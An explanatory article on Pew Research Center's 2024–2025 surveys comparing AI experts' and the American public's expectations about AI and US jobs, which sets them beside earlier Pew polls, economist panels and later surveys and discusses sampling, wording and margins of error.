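# Pew's 2025 survey of AI experts and the American public on AI and jobs

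## Polls on machines and jobs before the 2025 report

In April 2025 Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organization, published *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* by McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, which compares the American public's views on AI with those of people who work in the field. In its surveys, 64% of the public and 39% of the AI experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years.

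"AI expert" here means a US resident whose work or research relates to AI and who presented or published in 2023 or 2024 at one of 21 conferences chosen by Pew. "The public" means US adults aged 18 and over. Pew had been collecting opinions on machines and work since 2013, and economists had also voted on the subject. The answers differed a good deal, in part because different groups were asked different questions.

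### How a national poll works

A few thousand people can represent a whole country only if they are chosen at random. In 2015 Pew's interviewers dialed random landline and cellphone numbers. Its more recent polls use the American Trends Panel, a group of adults whom Pew recruits by drawing home addresses at random and who have agreed to take surveys regularly. Nearly every adult has some chance of being selected, unlike in an open web poll, where the respondents are people who care enough to take part.

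Pollsters weight survey answers because the people who respond never quite match the country's population. If college graduates make up 50% of a sample but 35% of adults, each graduate's answer counts as 0.7 of an answer and everyone else's as 1.3. Pew weights its panel by gender, race, ethnicity, party affiliation, education and other traits. Weighting cannot correct for differences in traits it leaves out. If people who fear computers avoid surveys in every age and education group, they will be underrepresented even after weighting, and nobody will notice.

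The margin of sampling error measures how far a poll's result is likely to be from the true figure because of chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If pollsters drew many such samples, about 95 results in 100 would fall within that margin of the true figure. With 2,001 people and an even split, the formula gives 2.2 percentage points. For a poll of that size, Smith (2016), in *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation*, reported a larger margin of 2.5 points, since weighting reduces precision. The margin was 3.4 points for the 1,100 workers in the sample and 5.3 for the 446 who did manual labor. These margins cover only chance, and Smith warned that question wording can also introduce error or bias.

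### What the wording changes

Pew asked whether AI will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the US over the next 20 years, and let respondents answer "not sure". The technology named, the country, the time frame and the answer choices each affect the result.

In 2015, Pew's telephone interviewers recorded "don't know" only when a respondent volunteered it, and 3% did so on the main automation question. In 2024, Pew listed "not sure" among the choices for the jobs question, and 16% of the public chose it, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), which reprints the question and its earlier results. If those people had been required to pick another answer, the share expecting fewer jobs could have been anywhere from 64% to 80%.

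A question's time horizon can affect forecasts about work and forecasts about jobs differently. Anyone who expects machines to do much of human work within 20 years must also expect it within 50, so agreement with that statement can only grow as the deadline moves back. But a person may consistently expect the number of jobs to fall by 2045 and recover by 2075. Pew has used a fixed date about 11 years away, a span of 50 years, the respondent's own lifetime, 20 years and "the long run". It also changed the rest of the question each time, so nobody can isolate the effect of the horizon from these polls.

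The largest differences appear when the question moves from the country's jobs to the respondent's own.

### Pew's record from 2014 to 2017

Pew began by polling people who followed technology for a living or out of strong interest. Together with Elon University, it invited more than 12,000 of them to answer questions online between November 25, 2013, and January 13, 2014. The question on employment asked whether AI applications and robotic devices would displace more jobs than they created by 2025. Of the 1,896 people who answered it, 48% said yes and 52% said no.

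Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014) deliberately calls this exercise a canvassing. Pew sent invitations to a list of known experts, email lists of Internet analysts and its own mailing list, and recipients chose whether to reply. Because respondents were not randomly sampled, the results have no margin of error. Only 19% of respondents described themselves as research scientists and 8% as technology developers or administrators, while a third chose "other". They were not AI experts in the sense of the 2025 report, and the 48% cannot be treated as an earlier measure of the later 39%.

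In their written answers, people on both sides expected machines to take over a lot of existing work, but they disagreed about whether new work would replace it. Vint Cerf, a vice president at Google, argued that technology has historically created more jobs than it destroyed, and that someone has to make and service the devices. Tom Standage, digital editor of *The Economist*, thought history was a poor guide because earlier revolutions were slower and moved people from one kind of unskilled work to another, whereas robots and AI threatened skilled work such as that of legal clerks. John Markoff of *The New York Times* objected that the question did not offer the answer he believed in, "too hard to predict".

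Pew's first national poll on the subject ran from June 10 to July 12, 2015. Of the 2,001 adults surveyed, 65% said that robots and computers would "definitely" (15%) or "probably" (50%) do much of the work currently done by humans within 50 years. Among respondents who had jobs, 80% thought their own job or occupation would definitely or probably still exist in its current form in 50 years.

Pew asked different questions in 2015 and 2024, so the similar results, 65% and 64%, do not show that opinion stayed the same. The 2015 question was about the work machines would do, and a person could say yes while still expecting plenty of new jobs, as half of the technology experts had.

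The 65% and the 80% cannot have been entirely different people. Going by Smith's breakdown by type of employer, about 60% of workers expected machines to do much of human work. If 80% of workers expected their own job to survive unchanged, at least 40% must have believed both. Only 11% of workers were at least somewhat concerned about losing their current job to machines or software, while 26% worried that their company was badly managed. Manual workers were more worried about machines than others, at 17% against 5%.

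In May 2017 Pew surveyed 4,135 adults on the subject again, using a different method. *Automation in Everyday Life* (Smith and Anderson, 2017) reports that respondents first read a scenario in which robots and computers might become able to do most of the jobs people do today. The idea worried 72% and made 33% enthusiastic (a person could be both), and 77% found it at least somewhat realistic. If it came true, 75% thought it unlikely that the economy would create many new, well-paying jobs for humans. That last figure is the closest the early polls came to a forecast of fewer jobs, but respondents were predicting what would follow from the scenario, not whether it would happen.

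Pew also asked how likely seven occupations were to be mostly replaced by machines within the respondent's lifetime. Seventy-seven percent of respondents thought this was likely for fast food workers, and 65% for insurance claims processors. Among workers, 30% thought it was likely for their own job or profession, and only 7% called it very likely. Nursing was the only one of the seven occupations with a figure below 30%.

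That confidence varied by industry and by past experience of automation. Among hospitality and service workers, 42% thought machines would probably do their job in their lifetime, compared with 18% in education. The largest gap was between workers who said they had already lost a job, pay or hours to automation and those who did not. The first group made up 6% of all adults, and 57% of those in work expected machines to take over their present job, compared with 28% of other workers. The experience may have changed their minds, or they may have held more exposed jobs, and one poll cannot separate the two explanations.

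### Other people's jobs and one's own

The 2015 and 2017 polls worded their questions about work in general and about the respondent's own job differently, so part of the gap might come from the wording. Pew removed most of that doubt in December 2022, when it asked 11,004 adults about the effect of AI in the workplace over the next 20 years, once for workers generally and once for themselves. *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (Rainie, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) found that 62% expected a major impact on workers and 28% expected a major impact on themselves. Similarly, 32% thought AI would hurt workers more than help them, as International Business Times' *US Employees Concerned Over Use Of AI In Hiring, Evaluating Performance* noted, while 15% thought so about themselves.

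Just 16% of respondents thought AI would help them personally more than it hurt them, and 30% expected the help and harm to balance. The biggest group, 38%, was not sure, compared with 22% who were unsure about workers in general. Much of what looks like confidence about one's own future is therefore uncertainty. The sample also included retired people, who have good reason to expect little personal effect from AI at work, but that cannot explain the earlier polls, in which only people with jobs answered the question about their own jobs.

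Pew again surveyed only workers on October 7–13, 2024, about two months after it had surveyed the public for the April 2025 report. *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (Lin and Parker, 2025) reports that, of 5,273 employed adults, 52% felt worried about how employers may use AI in the future and 36% felt hopeful. Asked about the long run, 32% said workplace AI would mean fewer job opportunities for them, 6% said more, 31% saw little difference and 13% were not sure. The remaining 17% had never heard of AI at work, and Pew did not ask them this question. Among those it did ask, just under two in five expected fewer opportunities for themselves, still far below the 64% of all adults who expected fewer jobs in the country. Lower-income workers were the most likely to expect fewer opportunities for themselves, at 37%, and upper-income workers the least, at 26%.

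People who expect fewer jobs overall but expect to keep their own are not necessarily fooling themselves. If AI removed one job in ten, there would be fewer jobs in the country, but nine workers in ten would still be right to expect to keep theirs. The two expectations are hard to defend together only when the predicted change is very large, as in 2015, when many workers thought that machines would do much of human work but that their own occupation would carry on as it was.

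### Economists as a third group

Economists who study labor markets were polled separately from the public and AI experts in the 2010s. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business runs a panel of senior economists at leading American universities, selected for distinction and for a range of fields, ages and political parties. The panelists vote on a statement and rate their confidence. The panel's organizers, the Initiative on Global Markets (2014), distinguish "uncertain," which means that the evidence is ambiguous, from "no opinion," which means that the subject is too far from the panelist's expertise. Pew's "not sure" option combines the two.

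In February 2014 the initiative asked economists whether they agreed that advancing automation had not historically reduced employment in the United States. Of 45 economists, 34 agreed, three were uncertain and one disagreed, according to the votes listed by name in *Robots*, from the Kent Clark Center, the initiative's successor. Nancy Stokey of Chicago remarked that if it had, almost no one would still be working after two centuries of automation. The economists were far more divided on wages, with only 15 agreeing that information technology and automation were a central reason for stagnant median pay.

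The panel was much less united about the future. In September 2017 it considered whether the spread of robots and AI would probably cause a large rise in long-term unemployment in advanced countries if labor market institutions and job training did not change. The Kent Clark Center's *Robots and Artificial Intelligence* reports that 16 of 42 agreed, 12 were uncertain and nine disagreed. Twelve of the 16 had also agreed in 2014 that automation had not reduced employment in the past, so even economists who accepted the historical record that many technology optimists rely on did not treat it as settling the question.

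The comments show that the votes depended heavily on the statement's wording. Larry Samuelson of Yale agreed but thought that retraining, which the statement ruled out by assumption, could soften the effect significantly. William Nordhaus, also of Yale, strongly disagreed, "for at least the next 20 years". Robert Shimer of Chicago disagreed too, but expected wages and labor force participation (the share of adults working or looking for work) to fall for some workers. People who stop looking for work are not counted as unemployed, so an economist could reject the prediction of more unemployment and still expect harm to workers.

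Economists elsewhere answered differently from the Americans. Chicago Booth's *If Robots Take Our Jobs, Will They Make It Up to Us?* reports that the school's European panel split on the same statement, with nearly a quarter uncertain. In the Economic Society of Australia's *National Economic Panel*, 58% of the economists who voted disagreed with a version about Australia and 18% agreed. All these panels are hand-picked, so their percentages describe only their members and have no margin of error.

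### Rising concern, 2021 to 2023

Pew also asks more broadly whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% by the summer of 2023. Between the last two polls, the "equally" group shrank from 46% to 36%. The 14-point rise in concern is far too large to be sampling error. Wording is also an unlikely cause, because Pew dropped an introductory description of AI after the 2021 poll and the figure barely moved. The timing suggests that ChatGPT was the cause, since OpenAI released it two weeks before the December 2022 poll and most people first encountered it in the months after that poll, but these polls contain no other evidence for this explanation.

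McClain and Park (2026) note in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that job loss was already among the top reasons for concern in 2021. However, the series measures feelings about AI in daily life, and a person may grow more concerned because of fake videos or lost privacy without changing their mind about employment. Pew's trend for the jobs question begins only in August 2024.

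## What Pew asked AI experts and the public in 2024, and what they answered

In August 2024, Pew asked 5,410 members of the American Trends Panel the jobs question. Over the next eleven weeks, it asked 1,013 AI experts the same question in the same words. The shared wording largely avoids the problem of comparing answers to different questions, but the comparison still depends on who the experts were.

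### The two samples

Pew ran the public survey from August 12 to 18, mostly online, and 91% of the invited panelists took part. The margin of sampling error is 1.6 percentage points. The response rate falls to 3% after counting people who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Weighting the responses to match population figures corrects some of the resulting bias.

Nobody has comparable figures for AI experts. McClain and colleagues explain that there is no ready list of AI experts in the United States to sample from, so Pew had to make one. After consulting outside advisers, its researchers picked the 21 conferences, which ranged from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning research meeting, to events on AI ethics and trade gatherings such as the AI in Finance Summit. They listed every author and presenter, removed people who lived abroad, and were left with 8,377 names. They found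 email addresses for 7,933 of them.

Pew sent the first 600 invitations in mid-August and got very few completed surveys back. It waited for the academic year to begin, rewrote the invitation and tested whether a $25 gift card would help. It launched the full survey on October 3, offering the gift card. By October 31 it had 1,013 replies, a response rate of 12%.

Brian Kennedy, a senior researcher at Pew, gave some of the reasons for this design in *Why and how we compared the public's views of artificial intelligence*. Pew used conferences to find people with many kinds of expertise, including in business and ethics. It surveyed only US residents so that it could compare them more directly with the American public. It also included meetings at NeurIPS for groups that are scarce in the field, such as women and Black researchers. Kennedy said the respondents do not represent the views of all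 AI experts.

Pew did not weight the experts' answers. It reports a margin of sampling error of 3.1 percentage points for them, but that figure means little because Pew wrote to every expert it could find instead of drawing a random sample. The larger uncertainty is whether the 12% who replied hold similar views to those who did not.

### Who counts as an expert

Of the experts who replied, 74% were men and 21% were women. Forty percent were students, 66% worked at a college or university, and 21% worked for a private company. About two-thirds had spent less than ten years working on or studying AI. The typical respondent was a fairly young academic researcher, probably because of the survey's method. A research conference may publish thousands of papers with several authors each, while a trade event has far fewer speakers.

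Pew did not seek out economists as a group, though some may have been on the list. The jobs question requires forecasting both what AI will be able to do and how many people employers will want once it can do it. Conference authors are well placed to judge what AI will be able to do. But employers' demand for workers depends on wages, prices and what customers buy with the money they save, which most machine-learning researchers do not study. The economists on the Chicago panel have roughly the opposite strengths. The experts' 39% is therefore best read as the opinion of people who know the technology well, not as a forecast by employment specialists.

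Surveys that recruit AI experts differently can get very different answers. In 2025, Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI, most of them in Europe, and 51% of them took a negative view of AI's long-term effect on society. In Pew's survey, 15% of experts expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next 20 years. With 76 people, chance alone could move a result by about 11 points, and the two surveys also differ in country, year and answer choices. Still, the gap is 36 points, and both groups can reasonably be called experts.

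Loakman and Lin also criticize Pew's design as American-centric and argue that using members of a survey panel caused substantial response bias. The first point is true, but Pew was asking about American jobs. The second applies only to Pew's sample of the public, which is stronger than its expert sample. It is also an odd criticism, because Pew chose its panelists at random, while Loakman and Lin found their own respondents through university email lists, Reddit and a survey-sharing site.

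### The jobs question

Pew asked, "Thinking about the U.S. over the next 20 years ..." and offered four choices. It reversed the order of "more jobs" and "fewer jobs" for some respondents so that neither had the advantage of always coming first.

| Answer | Public (%) | AI experts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More jobs | 5 | 19 |
| Fewer jobs | 64 | 39 |
| Will not make much difference | 14 | 33 |
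| Not sure | 16 | 10 |

If we leave out the people who were not sure, 77% of the public (64% out of 83%) and 43% of the experts (39% out of 91%) expected fewer jobs. This widens the gap between the groups from 25 percentage points to 34.

Most AI experts were not optimistic about employment. Twice as many expected fewer jobs as expected more. They look optimistic only compared with the public, where people who expected fewer jobs outnumbered those who expected more by about thirteen to one.

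"Fewer jobs" in the question could mean fewer than today or fewer than there would have been without AI, and in a country with a growing population those are different predictions. The answer "fewer" also covers losses of any size, so someone who expects AI to eliminate 1% of jobs could choose it, as could someone who expects AI to eliminate half. But the person who expects a 1% loss might just as reasonably choose "will not make much difference". If experts tended to do that more than the public did, part of the gap between them would come from how they read the choices.

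All the answers also date from 2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked the public again in June 2026, 71% expected fewer jobs.

### Ten occupations

Pew then asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in ten occupations. To keep the survey short, it asked each respondent about only five of them, so about 2,700 members of the public and 500 experts answered for each occupation.

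| Occupation | Fewer jobs: public (%) | Fewer jobs: experts (%) | More jobs: public (%) | More jobs: experts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cashiers | 73 | 73 | 2 | 3 |
| Factory workers | 67 | 60 | 4 | 9 |
| Journalists | 59 | 60 | 5 | 6 |
| Software engineers | 48 | 50 | 24 | 27 |
| Musicians | 45 | 35 | 5 | 9 |
| Teachers | 43 | 31 | 5 | 12 |
| Truck drivers | 33 | 62 | 5 | 6 |
| Mental health therapists | 29 | 27 | 12 | 27 |
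| Medical doctors | 28 | 18 | 7 | 13 |
| Lawyers | 23 | 38 | 10 | 13 |
| *Simple average* | *44.8* | *45.4* | *7.9* | *12.5* |

Averaged across the occupations on Pew's list, about 45% of both AI experts and the public expected fewer jobs. The two groups differed by less than one point on this average, though they differed by 25 points about jobs in general. Their answers were nearly the same for cashiers, journalists, software engineers and therapists.

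This near-tie depends a good deal on which ten occupations Pew chose, and most Americans work in none of them. Without truck drivers, the averages are 46% for the public and 44% for the experts. Without truck drivers or lawyers, they are 49% and 44%. The simple average also counts musicians and cashiers equally, although there are far more cashiers. Weighting the occupations by size could shift the result either way. Truck drivers, about whom the experts were gloomier, would count for more, but so would teachers and factory workers, about whom the public was gloomier.

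On average, 19% of the public chose "not sure" for each occupation, compared with 5% of the experts. Without these answers, the averages become roughly 55% for the public and 48% for the experts. The public is then more pessimistic on this question too, but by 7 points, compared with 34 points on the jobs question by the same calculation. Leaving out the "not sure" answers therefore reduces the contrast between the two sets of answers but does not remove it.

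Pew also asked whether the AI available at the time would do certain tasks better or worse than the people paid to do them. Among the experts, 51% thought AI would be better at driving people from place to place, compared with 19% of the public. The experts' forecast for truck drivers, the most striking single case, fits that view.

Medicine was an exception to the pattern. The experts were again more impressed by the technology, with 41% saying AI would make better diagnoses than professionals, compared with 26% of the public. But they were less likely to expect fewer doctors (18% against 28%). Many experts apparently think AI can take over an important part of a doctor's work without reducing the number of doctors. They may see diagnosis as only one part of the job, or expect cheaper diagnosis to bring in more patients.

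### Why the overall answers differ

One possible explanation is that the experts expect new jobs to replace many of the lost ones. Seventy-three percent expected fewer cashiers, while 52% expected AI to lead to more jobs overall or to make little difference. Those shares add up to 125%, so at least a quarter of the experts must have held both views, assuming that the half who were asked about cashiers resembled the other half. Those experts may have had new jobs in mind, or they may have thought cashiers too small a group to matter much to the total. For the public, the two shares add up to 92%, so it is possible that no one held both views.

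The public's answers are consistent with each other. Someone who expects large losses among cashiers and factory workers, and no change elsewhere, would answer "fewer" for two occupations out of ten and could still reasonably expect fewer jobs in total. The experts' answers do need explaining, because the experts were less pessimistic about the total than about the average occupation.

A German survey addressed replacement jobs more directly by asking about job losses and job creation separately. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 119 academic AI experts, about two-thirds of them in Germany, and 1,100 German adults to rate how likely various developments were within ten years. The scale ran from −100 (will not happen) to +100 (will happen).

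| Within ten years, AI… | Public | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| destroys many jobs | +46 | +57 |
| creates many jobs | −31 | +16 |

The experts thought it at least as likely as the public did that AI would destroy many jobs. The two groups differed much more on whether it would create many. Each participant rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so about 25 experts rated each one. With so few ratings, the 11-point difference on job losses could easily be due to chance, but the 47-point difference on job creation is much less likely to be. The sample was not random and the survey was not conducted in the United States, but it is still the best evidence here on this point, and it fits Pew's figures well.

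The experts did not all agree about AI's effect on jobs. Pew interviewed 30 of the surveyed experts at length, and *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* quotes some of them. One said AI creates some jobs but takes away far more, putting the numbers at "maybe 10 jobs" created and 1,000 taken away. Another, who did a lot of software engineering, looked forward to more automation of code even though it competed with that work, and said, "I think of AI as helping people along jobs."

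A second explanation is that a broad question about AI and jobs partly measures how people feel about AI. Pew's other results give this some support:

| | Public (%) | AI experts (%) | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23 | 73 | 50 |
| AI will have a positive effect on the economy | 21 | 69 | 48 |
| Extremely or very concerned about AI leading to job loss | 56 | 25 | 31 |
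| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64 | 39 | 25 |

Experts and the public differ most on whether AI's effects will be good or bad and less on how it will affect the number of jobs. Their answers about specific occupations are, on average, almost the same. We would expect this pattern if people's general feelings about AI influenced their answers to broad questions, but they answered specific questions by thinking about what a cashier or a lawyer does.

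The German data show some sign of such a general feeling. Members of the public who saw AI as riskier also tended to see it as less useful, with a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among experts. A technology can be both dangerous and useful, so the close link suggests that many people were reporting one overall opinion. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, suggested one source of that opinion in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. When Pew asked people to describe AI's risks in their own words, a notable share brought up science-fiction films, and Yam thought popular culture had prepared people to distrust AI in a way it never had with smartphones.

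But the experts may have a more positive view of the economy because they expect AI to raise productivity, rather than because of how they feel about it. Seventy-four percent of them thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make people more productive over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. People who expect a large rise in productivity have a reason to expect a stronger economy, and perhaps new jobs too. Both explanations could be true, and the published results cannot separate them. Pew could have learned more by asking those who did not expect fewer jobs whether they thought few would disappear or many new ones would appear.

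Knowledge of AI cannot fully explain the gap between experts and the public either, because experts' answers also differed by gender, which has little to do with such knowledge. Pew Research Center found that 74% of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the economy, compared with 57% of female experts. Men made up about three-quarters of the sample, but this accounts for little of its optimism. If half of the experts had been women, the share expecting a positive effect would have been about 66% instead of 69%, still more than three times the public's 21%.

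## Polls and expert forecasts since April 2025

Pew asked the public the jobs question again in June 2026 but did not resurvey the AI experts, so the current gap between the two groups is unknown. It would be 32 points if the experts' answers had not changed since 2024, which seems unlikely after two years of fast progress in AI. Other researchers have since surveyed various kinds of experts. One team asked both experts and the public for numerical answers and found almost no gap.

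### Public expectations through 2026

McClain and Park report that 71% of the 3,488 adults in Pew's June 2026 survey expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%. The net shift came from people who had expected little difference (down from 14% to 10%) or had been unsure (down from 16% to 14%).

The margin of sampling error on a change between two polls is √(*a*² + *b*²), where *a* and *b* are the margins on the individual polls. Pew's margins were 1.6 points in 2024 and 1.8 points in 2026, so the margin on the change is about 2.4 points, and a seven-point rise is well outside it.

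Pessimism rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%. They were less pessimistic than people aged 30 to 64 in 2024, but now match that group. Even if only one respondent in ten was under 30, the margin of error on this change would be about 8 points, so the rise is probably real. The rise from 69% to 72% among people aged 50 to 64 could easily be chance.

The share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life barely changed, from 51% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, so general concern about AI does not explain the overall rise. Among people aged 50 to 64, that share fell from 56% to 47%, yet they were no less likely to expect job losses. Among under-30s, however, it rose from 39% to 55%, which may well have made them more likely to expect job losses.

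Gallup and Bentley University ask about a shorter period, the next ten years, and get higher figures. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% of Americans now expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs, compared with 75% in 2023 and 2024 and 73% in 2025. Samples of 1,000 people a year would be large enough to reliably distinguish 79% from 73%, but not from 75%, so the evidence for a rise since 2025 is stronger than for a rise since 2023 or 2024. The share again changed most among young adults, rising from 62% to 75% in a year.

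In Gallup's data, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%. But respondents also became more impressed by the technology. Fewer said AI was worse than people at driving (down seven points), financial advice (six) and medical advice (five), and most of those who changed their minds now thought AI did about as well. People who come to think AI drives as well as a person have an obvious reason to expect fewer jobs for drivers.

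Quinnipiac University's telephone polls, which ask about "job opportunities for people" without specifying a time period, showed the biggest jump. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that 56% of respondents expected a decrease in April 2025, and *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported 70% in March 2026. The margin of error on that change is a little over 4 points, so the 14-point rise is larger than sampling error would explain. Adults born from 1997 on were the most likely to expect a decrease, at 81%, and those born before 1946 were the least likely, at 57%.

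YouGov (2026), polling for *The Economist*, found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026, when 63% expected the number of US jobs to decrease. Both pollsters could be right if most of the change Quinnipiac measured came before September 2025. YouGov also polls people who signed up for its panel, whereas Quinnipiac dials numbers at random.

Following each pollster's own trend is safer than comparing levels between pollsters. About 18% of YouGov's respondents chose none of the three substantive answers, compared with 5% of Quinnipiac's. Without those respondents, the share expecting fewer jobs is 77% for YouGov and 74% for Quinnipiac, which reverses their order. The same calculation for Pew's June 2026 survey gives 83%.

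TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that the United States was the third most pessimistic country in an international Pew survey.

### Growth without jobs, and people's own jobs

In October 2026 Axios and the polling company CivicScience surveyed more than 7,300 adults online for a new index of opinion on AI. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the results as net scores (positive answers minus negative ones). The score was +10 for the statement that AI will lead to faster economic growth and −30.4 for the statement that it will create more jobs. Growth was the only one of six measures with a positive score.

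Berkowitz reads this as a gap between the effects people expect AI to have on the country and on themselves. That seems wrong, because the number of jobs, like growth, describes the whole country. A simpler reading is that many people expect AI to raise output without raising employment. They may also not expect to benefit from that growth. In YouGov's February poll, 45% thought AI's overall effect on the economy would be mostly negative, and 16% thought mostly positive.

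Workers have also become more worried about their own jobs, though most still are not. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of employed adults who were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete hardly changed between 2023 and April 2025, then rose from 21% to 30% by March 2026. The margin of error on that rise is about 5 points. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports a similar rise in Gallup's polling about technology in general, from 20% to 27% in a year.

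Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports a survey of 1,250 employed adults in which about 3% said they had already lost a job to AI and 6% said they had gotten a job that AI created. The survey missed anyone who had lost a job and not found another, so 3% is probably too low. Berkowitz mentions a poll in which more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. The two results are compatible. If 3% of workers had lost a job to AI, a person who knew ten randomly chosen workers would have a 26% chance of knowing at least one who had.

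### Asking for numbers

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked experts and the public how large the changes would be. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who worked at AI companies or on AI policy at think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters have a record of very accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The 52 AI professionals are a different group from Pew's AI experts, who were mostly academics.

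The main question about work was what the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, would be at the beginning of 2030 and of 2050. Participants gave low, middle and high estimates for each date. They then made forecasts conditional on slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, and gave the probability of each scenario.

The table shows the median forecast in each group, as a percentage of adults.

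| Group | 2030 | 2050 | 2030 if AI progress is rapid | 2050 if AI progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 61.0 | 58.3 | 59.1 | 55.0 |
| AI industry and policy professionals | 61.1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| Superforecasters | 62.0 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 54.6 |
| Public | 62.0 | 60.0 | 60.6 | 57.7 |

The rate was 62.6% in January 2025, so the median person in every group expected only a small fall by 2030. By February 2026, as the survey closed, the rate had already fallen to 62%, so the public's median forecast for 2030 implied no further fall.

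The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary by the organization that helped run the study, compares the economists' forecast for 2050 with the Congressional Budget Office's projection of about 62.2%. The economists' figure is well below that, but AI accounts for little of the difference. Economists expected 59.2% in 2050 even if AI progress was slow, only about one point above their main forecast. One point of the adult population is between two and three million people, in a labor force of roughly 167 million.

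In the rapid-progress scenario, AI systems would surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They would outperform all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots could help in any home or factory. The researchers told participants that the scenario described what AI could do, and that regulation or slow adoption might delay its use. Under this scenario, the median economist expected labor force participation to fall to 55% by 2050. The annual rate was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs.

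To estimate AI's share of that fall, Karger and colleagues subtracted the slow-progress forecast of 59.2% from today's 62%, which leaves a fall of 2.8 points that would happen anyway. The full fall under rapid progress is 7 points, so about 4.2 points are due to AI, or roughly 10 million people after rounding down. The economists were very unsure of this forecast. Their median low and high estimates for 2050 were 45.5% and 61%, and each economist saw a one-in-ten chance of a result below their own low estimate.

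On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. These probabilities may already be out of date. In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate group that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly, gave rapid progress a higher probability than this study's participants had, but made similar economic forecasts.

Karger and colleagues broke down the total spread in economists' forecasts of labor force participation in 2050. Individual economists' uncertainty about what would happen within a given scenario accounted for 57% of it, and disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect work accounted for 40%. Disagreement about how likely rapid progress was accounted for 0.2%. Some of the 40% may reflect different ideas of what "rapid" meant, since each scenario combined progress in software and robotics.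 Even so, the result suggests that knowing how fast AI will improve, which is the sort of thing Pew's AI experts know most about, would settle only a small part of the argument about jobs.

### Asking economists for a direction

The University of Chicago's panel of senior economists voted in May 2026 on whether the use of AI over the next ten years would lead to "a substantial increase in the unemployment rates in advanced countries." Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports that, weighted by each panelist's confidence, almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed. More of the panel had agreed with a similar statement in 2017, though that statement assumed no changes in job training.

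Only 10% of Pew's AI experts had chosen "not sure" on the jobs question. The economists may be more willing to say that the evidence is ambiguous, and the word "substantial" gave them more to be uncertain about. Eric Maskin of Harvard was sure many jobs would go but said nobody yet knows how many new ones will appear. The panel was more worried about pay, and more than half agreed that AI would hurt the earnings potential of large numbers of high-skilled workers.

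In July 2026, the job site Indeed asked a panel of 120 economists and labor market experts whether AI would be good or bad for US employment over the next year. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reports that 52% expected at least a mild drag, 35% a net gain and 13% no effect, though not all panelists answered the questions about AI. The panel placed software development near the top of its lists of both the biggest losers and the biggest winners. Pew's AI experts had also been split on that occupation two years earlier.

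### Why the gap nearly vanishes

The gap may shrink partly because Pew's answer "fewer jobs" covers losses of any size. Just over half of the members of Indeed's panel expected AI to hold back employment, but their average forecast was for unemployment to rise only from 4.2% to about 4.4% by the end of 2026. Many of the people who answered "fewer jobs" in Pew's public survey could likewise have expected small losses.

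This explanation is incomplete, though. People who choose "fewer" more often than experts do should still give somewhat lower numbers, but the public did not in Karger and colleagues' study. Under rapid progress, the public expected the smallest fall of any group, with a median of 57.7% for 2050 compared with 54% to 55% for the others.

The most likely reason is that the participation rate means little to most people. The researchers showed participants a chart of its history, and they acknowledge that forecasters may have stuck too closely to it. Anyone without a firm idea of what the rate should be could reasonably pick a number near the last one on the chart. Some of the public's other answers were much further from the economists', which fits this explanation. Fifty-seven percent of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists. Under rapid progress, economists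 expected care and service work to grow from 46% of the labor force to 57% by 2050, while the public expected it to shrink to 42%. This difference also fits the idea that experts and the public disagree mainly about whether new work will replace the old.

Participation also measures something different from the number of jobs. If the adult population grew by about 6%, a participation rate of 58.3% would keep the labor force at today's size. An economist could therefore forecast a clear fall in participation and still tell Pew that AI will not make much difference to jobs.

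The samples differ as well. Karger and colleagues recruited the public from an online service whose members take surveys for pay, and people willing to complete a questionnaire that took eight hours on average are unlikely to be typical of the public. About 3% of the invited experts finished it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, and the researchers partly corrected for this by weighting. The difference in time horizon probably matters least, because 2050 is only a few years beyond the 20 years in Pew's question.

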